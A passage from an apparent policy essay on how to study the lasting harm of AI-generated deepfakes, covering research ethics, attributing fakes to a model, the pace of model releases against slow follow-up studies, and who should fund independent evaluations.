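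No researcher could ethically run this experiment with a sexualized deepfake of a child. Researchers would have to rely on results from false confessions by adults, which may not transfer well to the abuse that matters most in schools. Surveys of victims avoid this problem, but Lai and colleagues warn that asking women whether intimate fakes drove them out of politics could retraumatize them, and that some would not want to draw attention to the material by naming it as the reason they left.

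The results could also help abusers, who could use a public ranking of which fakes damage people longest to decide what to make. Hackenburg and colleagues faced a similar risk in their 2026 study and published only 24 example conversations, partly because others could use annotated transcripts to train more persuasive models. Deepfake researchers could likewise publish their statistics and share the clips only with other researchers.

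### Tracing harm to one model

Unlike in an experiment, researchers studying a fake from a school often don't know which model made it. Lai and colleagues note that detection tools vary in reliability and that people can remove or fake watermarks. A pupil may also use one program to make a picture and another to edit it. Researchers could ask the police or the pupil who made it, but in the Louisiana case the sheriff never identified the program in public releases.

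For most purposes, however, attribution to one company's model is unnecessary. A study that shows how long a certain kind of picture causes harm is relevant to every developer whose model can make such pictures. Attribution matters mainly for determining liability or comparing products.

### Slow studies, fast releases

A study with a three-month follow-up takes at least half a year, including recruitment and analysis, and developers will often have replaced the model by then. Hackenburg and colleagues held their conversations between October 2025 and May 2026, with models that included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and recontacted participants in September. By October, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues were testing Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6.

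This is a good reason not to make every release wait for a follow-up study, but it doesn't justify skipping such studies. People's memories and friendships change far more slowly than models do. If researchers studied features of the fakes, such as what they accuse someone of and how real they look, the results could apply to later models that produce similar pictures. Developers could then keep using quick output tests, while researchers repeated the slow study every year or two to check that the scores still predicted damage. Researchers would also have to repeat it if viewers' habits changed, for example if people stopped trusting video altogether.

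### Who pays

Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that studying AI in context has a reputation for being slower and more expensive than benchmarking. They suggest shared testing centers where universities, companies and civil society contribute expertise. Governments could also support such studies, as the UK AI Security Institute did with the 2026 persuasion study.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard recommend making independent evaluation a condition of funding for AI systems and including its cost in the deployment budget. Eticas conducts such evaluations, so it would benefit from this rule. Still, its experience supports another of their recommendations, to commit by contract, before the results are known, to publishing them. Eticas delivered its audit of the child-welfare system in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned the audit never released it.

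Their funding rule would work for a ministry that needs a development loan, but hardly for an undressing app that makes money from subscriptions. Large developers could afford the actor study, but each has a reason to let a competitor pay for it, because all of them could use the results. Governments or a fund that all large developers pay into therefore seem the most realistic sources of money for a first study. Independent researchers would choose the clips and publish the analysis plan before collecting any ratings.
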